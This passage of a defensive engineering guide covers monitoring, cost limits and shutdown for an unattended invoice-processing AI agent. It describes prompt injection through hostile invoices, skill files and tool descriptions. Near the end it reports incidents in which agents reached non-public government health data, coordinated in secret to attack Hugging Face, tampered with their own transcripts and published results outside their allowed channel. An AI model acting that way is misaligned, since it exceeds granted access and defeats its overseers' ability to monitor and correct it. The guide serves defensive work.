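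The shared cache in the Cline case was a similar problem, with files instead of notes. Teams should look for any storage, such as folders, package caches and search indexes, that an agent that takes input from strangers shares with a more privileged job, and give the privileged job its own copy.

Hostile instructions can also arrive in the agent's own components, such as skill files and tool descriptions, which enter the model's context in run after run without an attacker having to send an email. Ox Security, which sells protection against such threats, analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the firm found prompt injection or manipulated tool descriptions in 22% of the MCP servers and 26% of the skills that it had flagged as suspicious. Since agents in the Azure runtime inherit new skills by default, somebody should read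 each new skill file in full before deployment. For a remote MCP server, the team should save the approved tool descriptions and prevent the program from starting if they change.

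## Monitoring unattended runs, capping their cost and stopping them

The agent that read the hostile invoice drafted a payment of €1,200 instead of €1,020, sent the supplier the company's internal notes and finished normally. A standard function dashboard would show that run as a success that took about half a minute. Function platforms count runs and errors and measure duration and memory. These figures show crashes, timeouts and overload, but not whether the payment was right.

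Platforms also miss some agent failures that they would catch in an ordinary function. If the purchase order system returns an error, a function usually stops and the platform counts a failure. An agent program often passes the error to the model as text, and the model may carry on without the order. The run then ends normally with an answer, so the platform counts a success. The agent's own report is also weak evidence that the task succeeded, as Li's tests of duplicate actions showed.

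A team therefore needs to record what the agent did in each run and check the outcome against a system that the agent doesn't control.

### What to record for each run

The table lists what someone would need to reconstruct an invoice run months later. The field names come from the *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* of OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring data.

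| Item | Example from an invoice run | Standard field |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Email identifier, attempt number | None specific to agents |
| Identities | Sender, managed identity, Outlook account | None specific to agents |
| Agent and instructions | Version 14, with a fingerprint of the instruction file | `gen_ai.agent.name`, `gen_ai.agent.version` |
| Model | The model requested and the model that answered | `gen_ai.request.model`, `gen_ai.response.model` |
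| Each tool call | `draft_payment`, order 10482, €1,020, and the result | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`, `gen_ai.tool.call.result` |
| Tokens | 62,100 in, 990 out | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`, `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` |
| Final effect | The draft as the accounting system stores it | None specific to agents |

The team has to add its own fields for items that have no standard one. TinyFish, a web-agent vendor, points out that the conventions identify the software that ran but not who authorised it or under what constraints. For the invoice agent, the record should therefore include the account behind the Outlook connection and the version of the payment rules in force at the time.

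Two fields identify the model because the requested name may be a general one that the provider later points to a newer version. If the agent starts misreading totals on a Tuesday, the second field can show whether the model changed on Monday. The final effect should come from a fresh query to the accounting system, because the tool's reply may be missing or wrong, for example after a timeout.

OpenTelemetry stores each operation as a span, a record with a start, an end and a set of fields. The spans of one run form a tree called a trace. A shortened trace of an invoice run could look like this:

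```
invoke_agent Supplier Invoice Agent
  chat
  execute_tool read_email
  chat
  execute_tool execute_python
  chat
  execute_tool lookup_order
  chat
  execute_tool draft_payment
  chat
  execute_tool reply_to_supplier
  chat
```

OpenTelemetry's names for generative AI attributes are still changing. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June, where they had the status "Development" and no official release as of 21 August. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes in every version from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. After that update, an alarm that filters on the old name would stop finding anything, without producing an error. The team should pin the version it uses and test every alarm by triggering it after each upgrade.

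### One identifier across the logs

An invoice run leaves evidence in several places. The agent trace records the steps, the platform log records the start time and any crash, and the cloud provider's audit log records calls to that provider's services. Each normally uses its own identifiers.

AWS recommends matching two of these logs by request ID to see who ran which command. CloudTrail, the audit log, records who called AgentCore, when, from which network address and with what result. CloudWatch Logs, which collects program output, receives the text of any command run in a session through AgentCore's command interface. The agent's program still has to log its own tool calls, because CloudTrail doesn't cover what happens in an outside accounting system.

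On Azure, the function app can send its logs to Application Insights, Microsoft's monitoring service. The agent runtime logs by default, but the `logger` setting in the agent file can turn this off. A developer might turn logging off to reduce output during a test and forget to turn it back on. Foundry hosted agents have built-in OpenTelemetry tracing, and the command `azd ai agent monitor --tail 100` prints their latest log lines.

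None of these identifiers reaches the accounting system, so the team should create one of its own. The email's identifier and the attempt number are enough:

```
run_id = email_id + "/" + attempt
```

The program writes this value to every span and log line, to the reference field of the draft payment and to its record of the reply. An investigator can then trace a suspicious payment back to the email and find all attempts to process that email.

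Monitoring tools may need a standard field as well. Honeycomb, a monitoring vendor, groups the spans in a conversation by `gen_ai.conversation.id` and requires that field on every span. OpenTelemetry asks libraries to fill it in only when the value is readily available. A queue-triggered run may have no session identifier, so the invoice agent's program should put the `run_id` in that field.

To test the monitoring, somebody picks a draft payment at random once a month and tries to find the original email, the model used and every tool call within ten minutes.

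### What logs omit and what they collect

OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out message text, instructions and tool definitions unless the team opts in. A trace of the hostile invoice would then show that the model read an email and drafted a payment, but not the hidden passage that caused the wrong amount. Recording the text puts suppliers' names, prices and bank details in the log, and OpenTelemetry warns that the message fields are likely to hold personal data.

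The best compromise is to keep the short fields in the normal log and the full text in a separate store that few people can read, with a fixed deletion date. The trace then needs only a link to the text. If the team uses a model to search these records, that model should have no tools, because hostile text in the records can influence it too.

Many monitoring systems keep only a sample of traces to save storage. A sample is enough for measuring speed, but a team that keeps 10% of its traces will have no trace for about nine in ten wrong payments. If an agent changes business records, the team should keep a complete record of every run.

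Even a full trace contains only what the program logs. Code in an AgentCore microVM can use the agent's role without making a tool call, and that activity would not appear in the agent's trace. If the code calls AWS services, CloudTrail can record those calls. Comparing CloudTrail with the traces can therefore reveal calls made under the agent's role that match no step in any trace, and these need an explanation.

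The agent's identity should be able to add log entries but not change or delete them, so that a compromised agent can't remove the evidence. For the same reason, logs should leave the environment during the run, especially since AWS wipes a microVM's memory at the end of its session.

### Turning the record into alarms

On AWS, a metric filter counts log lines that match a pattern, and an alarm notifies somebody when the count passes a limit. Azure and other providers have similar features. For the invoice agent, these alarms would cover most of the problems described so far:

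| Signal | Alarm condition | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual tool | Any call to a tool outside the approved list | Stop all runs |
| Unusual recipient | Any reply to an address that is not in the supplier record | Stop all runs |
| Repeated action | A second draft for the same supplier and invoice number | Hold both drafts |
| Many steps | More than 15 in one run | Send the invoice to a person |
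| Refused requests | More than two refusals by a policy or a network rule in one run | Stop the run and read its trace |
| Spending | More than $20 in an hour | Hold the queue |
| Silence | Emails arrive but no run starts for an hour | Check the trigger and the Outlook connection |
| Wrong outcome | A draft that disagrees with the order or delivery | Block its release |

The first two conditions should be impossible if the permissions are right, so a single case is enough to stop everything. Silence is easy to forget because a broken agent that never runs produces no errors, spending or unusual behaviour. The first sign of trouble may be a supplier asking to be paid.

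Outcome checks catch the most mistakes because they work however a mistake arose. Every night, ordinary code can compare the day's runs with the accounting system. Each draft should belong to exactly one email, and each email should have led to a draft or a handover to a person. The amount should equal the delivered quantities multiplied by the agreed prices. The hostile invoice fails the amount check, and so does a misreading of €1,020 as €1,200. If people may release drafts during the day, the code has to make this comparison before each release.

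Some of these alarms will be false, and the acceptable rate depends on volume. If one run in 50 triggers a false alarm, the small company has four to check among its 200 month-end invoices. At the same rate, the service that handles two emails a second, or 172,800 a day, would have 3,456 false alarms a day. Nobody can read that many traces, so a large service has to hold doubtful cases automatically and alert a person only when the rate changes or many cases share a cause.

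### What a run costs in tokens

Suppose an invoice run has nine steps, about the average in Sreenivasa's data. A straightforward invoice needs only six or so, but some need more. Suppose also that each step sends 6,900 tokens on average and receives 110, at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Without caching, one run costs:

9 × (6,900 × $4 + 110 × $20) ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ $0.27

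Input accounts for 93% of this amount, because every call resends the conversation. Prices change often and vary widely between models, so the team should use its provider's current rates in the formula. The table shows the result at a few illustrative rates.

| Price per million tokens (input / output) | One run | 200 invoices | Two events a second for an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 / $5 | $0.07 | $13 | $480 |
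| $4 / $20 | $0.27 | $54 | $1,930 |
| $10 / $50 | $0.67 | $134 | $4,830 |

At the middle rates, the month-end burst costs about as much as a business lunch, but two events a second for a whole day would cost about $46,000. A popular service might expect that many events, while a small company would see them only if its agent had started triggering itself or somebody had flooded the mailbox.

Caching can lower the bill considerably, because many providers store the processed beginning of a conversation and charge less when the next call repeats it. If 80% of the input came from the cache at a tenth of the normal price, the run would cost about $0.09. Some providers charge extra for storage. Stored copies also expire, so the actual share of cached input has to come from the run records. OpenTelemetry includes cached tokens in the total input count and also reports them separately. A cost report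 should subtract them from the total before applying the full price, or it will overstate the bill.

Averages also hide the cost of a single stuck run. If the first call sends 2,900 tokens and each later call sends 1,000 more than the one before, nine calls average 6,900, as in the example. An agent that retries the same failing lookup every three seconds could make 300 calls before reaching the Azure runtime's default limit of 900 seconds. It would send about 46 million tokens and cost $184, provided the model accepts a conversation that long. If the queue then restarts the run until all five attempts have failed, processing that one invoice costs more than $900.

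### Alerts and hard limits

A budget alert notifies somebody that spending has passed a threshold, but it doesn't stop the spending, and it may arrive late because cloud providers take time to add up usage. If an alert came eight hours after a loop started costing $1,930 an hour, the company would already owe more than $15,000. Budget alerts are good for noticing that the agent costs a little more each month, but stopping a loop requires a limit that takes effect before the next model call.

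| Control | What it limits | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Budget alert | Nothing by itself | It can arrive hours late, or at night |
| Output limit per call | The length of one answer | It can cut off a tool request halfway |
| Time limit | The length of a run | A fast loop can be expensive within it |
| Step limit | The number of model calls in a run | One step can still read a very long document |
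| Token limit per run | The cost of a run | The program has to count before each call |
| Concurrency limit | How fast all runs together spend money | It doesn't limit the total |
| Daily spending limit | The total | Legitimate invoices wait when it is reached |

A limit of 20 steps reduces the cost of the stuck run from $184 to about $1. The longest session in Sreenivasa's data had 19 steps, so this limit would rarely interrupt normal work.

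In June 2026, Microsoft's documentation for its Azure preview runtime listed a timeout but no setting for steps, tokens or spending. The 240-second timeout suggested earlier still allows about 80 calls, which would cost around $14. For a tighter limit, the team can write its own agent loop or send model requests through a small proxy that limits each `run_id` to 20 calls. Many model providers also offer a quota on tokens per minute, which applies to the whole app.

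Limiting concurrency caps hourly spending. With four runs at a time and 33 seconds per run, the agent can complete at most 436 runs an hour and spend about $117, however many emails arrive. If every run went to the 20-step limit at the same pace, the agent would spend about $200 an hour.

A daily spending limit needs a counter that all runs share. The program has to reserve the highest possible cost of a call before making it, then replace the reservation with the actual cost:

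```
worst_case = input_tokens * input_price
           + max_output_tokens * output_price

if spent + reserved + worst_case > daily_limit:
    hand the invoice to a person
else:
    reserved = reserved + worst_case
    call the model
    reserved = reserved - worst_case
    spent = spent + actual_cost
```

The comparison and the reservation have to happen as one operation in the database. Otherwise, if 66 runs read the counter when one dollar is left, they could all make another call against that same dollar.

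A run that reaches a limit should end without an error, because an error makes the queue start the run again with a new allowance of steps and tokens. The program should mark the message as handled and send the invoice to a person with a note about how far the run got.

### How to stop the agent

When an alarm is real, the team should follow a fixed order of steps to stop the agent, because each step leaves something running that the next must handle.

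| Step | What it stops | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Disable the agent's trigger | New runs from the queue | Runs in progress, chat endpoints, other agents with the same fault |
| 2. Hold or drain the queue | The loss of waiting invoices, or the backlog | Every run that has already taken a message |
| 3. End active sessions | Agent loops and the code in their environments | Separate sandboxes, paused runs, requests on their way |
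| 4. Revoke credentials | New requests under the agent's identities | Tokens that some services accept until they expire |
| 5. Preserve logs | Automatic deletion of the evidence | Other systems that act on the agent's output |
| 6. Undo effects | Harm from drafts, notes and files | Anything that people outside have read or done |

Before starting, somebody should ask the accounts department not to release any payment the agent drafted. That takes one phone call and prevents the most expensive consequence.

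The team has to **disable the agent's trigger** before ending any runs, because otherwise the queue would restart them. It should leave the mailbox function on so that new invoices collect in the queue. Changing the trigger setting on Azure can restart the function app and interrupt runs in progress, so the team should test the change in staging to see what happens to those runs.

The queue then contains the invoices that arrived in the meantime. The team can drain it by letting the agent process them before the trigger is turned off, which is reasonable if the only problem was an unexpected volume. If the agent's results are wrong, the team should keep the messages unprocessed, because deleting them would lose both legitimate invoices and evidence. Storage queue messages expire after seven days unless the sender chose another period, so the team needs to copy them if the stop will last longer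 than that.

**Ending sessions** matters more for long runs than for short ones. Most 33-second invoice runs end on their own within a minute. A background job on AgentCore could continue for hours. To stop such jobs, the operator has to call `StopRuntimeSession` with the identifier of each session, which the run records should contain. In the Azure design, stopping the function app ends the agent loops, but Python code in a separate sandbox can run for up to 220 seconds more. Durable runs that are waiting for a supplier's answer use no compute, so they are easy to miss. The operator has to cancel those too, or they will resume days later.

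**Revoking credentials** cuts off access for anything still running. The credentials to revoke include those of the managed identity or execution role, the authorised Outlook connection and any API keys. A service that checks only a token's signature and expiry date will keep accepting it until it expires, so it is safer to also block the agent's identity in the accounting system. The operator should then try the old credentials to confirm that they fail, as Cline's maintainers now do.

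**Preserving logs** means copying the traces, audit logs, session history and failed messages to a place where normal deletion rules don't apply. Anything held only in a microVM's memory is gone by this point, so a team that suspects a break-in should take a snapshot before ending the session, if the platform can save one.

**Undoing effects** starts with the run records, which the team uses to list every action since the last run it trusts. The team then deletes or corrects the drafts, removes notes from the agent's memory and writes to affected suppliers. It can send a correction after a wrong email, but it can't undo the disclosure if that email revealed the company's negotiating position.

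If data is leaving the company, the team should revoke access before ending sessions, because blocking one mail account takes seconds and ending hundreds of sessions takes longer. Many runs will then fail halfway, and somebody will have to work out which of them had already submitted a payment.

A stop flag that the program checks gives finer control than the platform's switches. The program reads the flag from a database before every tool call and ends the run if the flag is set, so an action in progress can finish but no new one starts. The flag doesn't help against an attacker who controls the program, so measures outside the program are still necessary.

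Once the team knows the cause, it may want to return to an earlier version, which Microsoft's Foundry hosted agents allow by keeping versioned deployments. Going back restores the code and instructions, but not the agent's memory or permissions. To restart carefully, the team can have the agent process ten of the held invoices, one at a time, and compare the results with a person's before restoring normal concurrency.

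### What three incidents in 2026 show about detection

The best-documented failures of 2026 happened inside OpenAI and involved agents the company was using or testing itself, not customers' cloud functions. These agents had more freedom than the invoice agent, and some ran with reduced safeguards, so the incidents are poor evidence of how often a business agent will cause harm, but better evidence of how long people take to notice failures.

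**The Medicare portal.** In the early hours of 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent was researching public medical spending in Australia. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then gained access to the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance programme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from documents tabled in parliament:

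| Date | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens non-public files | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the government agency responsible | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness | 88 |

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records. It discovered the access in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so a record existed, but apparently no alarm had prompted anyone to read it in June. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why the government's systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

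An alarm on refused requests could have caught the failed attempt at the first agency the same day. The dates also suggest keeping logs for longer than the 30 days in AWS's sample design for network records. That would have been too short for OpenAI's review, and far too short for the Australian agency, which heard about the access after 83 days.

OpenAI's email went to a public inbox that the agency checked once a day, and nobody read it for almost 36 hours. At the invoice company, a warning could easily go unseen by any person. A supplier's complaint about a strange reply would go to the invoice address, where the mailbox function might drop it because it has no attachment, or the agent might answer it. Every reply should therefore include a person's contact details, and messages without an invoice should go to someone who reads them promptly.

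In July, agents in an OpenAI security evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had intended to keep the agents apart, but they coordinated on a message board that nobody had approved. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, describes how they did this in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which its investigators spent six days at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack.

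Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, admits in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she had expected a few agents that had escaped separately or a small group with a common origin. A monitor that examines one run at a time could lead an operator to make the same mistake. The agents averaged fewer than 60 messages each, which might not stand out in a long run, but 1,200 supposedly separate runs using the same unexpected files would. For the invoice agent, a simple equivalent is an alarm that goes off when runs for different suppliers read or write the same file, cache entry or record for no known reason.

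Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that agents had been leaving each other notes since May. OpenAI took the affected service offline and rebuilt it in early July, but by 8 July the agents had found another way to exchange messages. After fixing a boundary, a team should therefore watch for agents achieving the same result another way before it restores full access.

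TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents found ways to "spoof, edit or delete" their own transcripts, a good reason to keep logs where an agent can't change them. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) recounts that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, because a manual review was "completely infeasible" in the time they had. They noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident that they would have detected any. Structured log fields reduce the need for a model's interpretation, because ordinary code can search them for a payment or a recipient.

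OpenAI responded with tighter network access, more isolated sandboxes, more monitoring of the models' reasoning and faster escalation. It also plans to pause some activity when nobody can quickly explain a security alert. A company could copy this last rule by putting the invoice queue on hold if no person has explained a serious alarm within 30 minutes. At worst, some suppliers would wait until morning for a reply.

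OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model did things that the company's earlier tests had not revealed. In one case, it published a result on a public site, although it had been told to report only in Slack. Earlier models had given up when they met the same restriction. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs.

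OpenAI then added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, because actions that each look acceptable can together lead to something nobody would approve. The same can happen with a series of invoice drafts that each stay below the payment limit. When the monitor flags a possible attempt by the model to get around a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue.

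To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and the company judged the missed ones to be low in severity. It gives no detection rate, and a replayed model doesn't always repeat its earlier behaviour. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. It said the first version was deliberately conservative and that it was still working to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

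This design depends on a user being there to answer the alert. When an email starts an agent at night, no user is there, so a paused run needs an owner, a deadline and a default action if nobody answers in time. For the invoice agent, the default can be to end the run without paying the invoice and put it on an employee's list for the morning.
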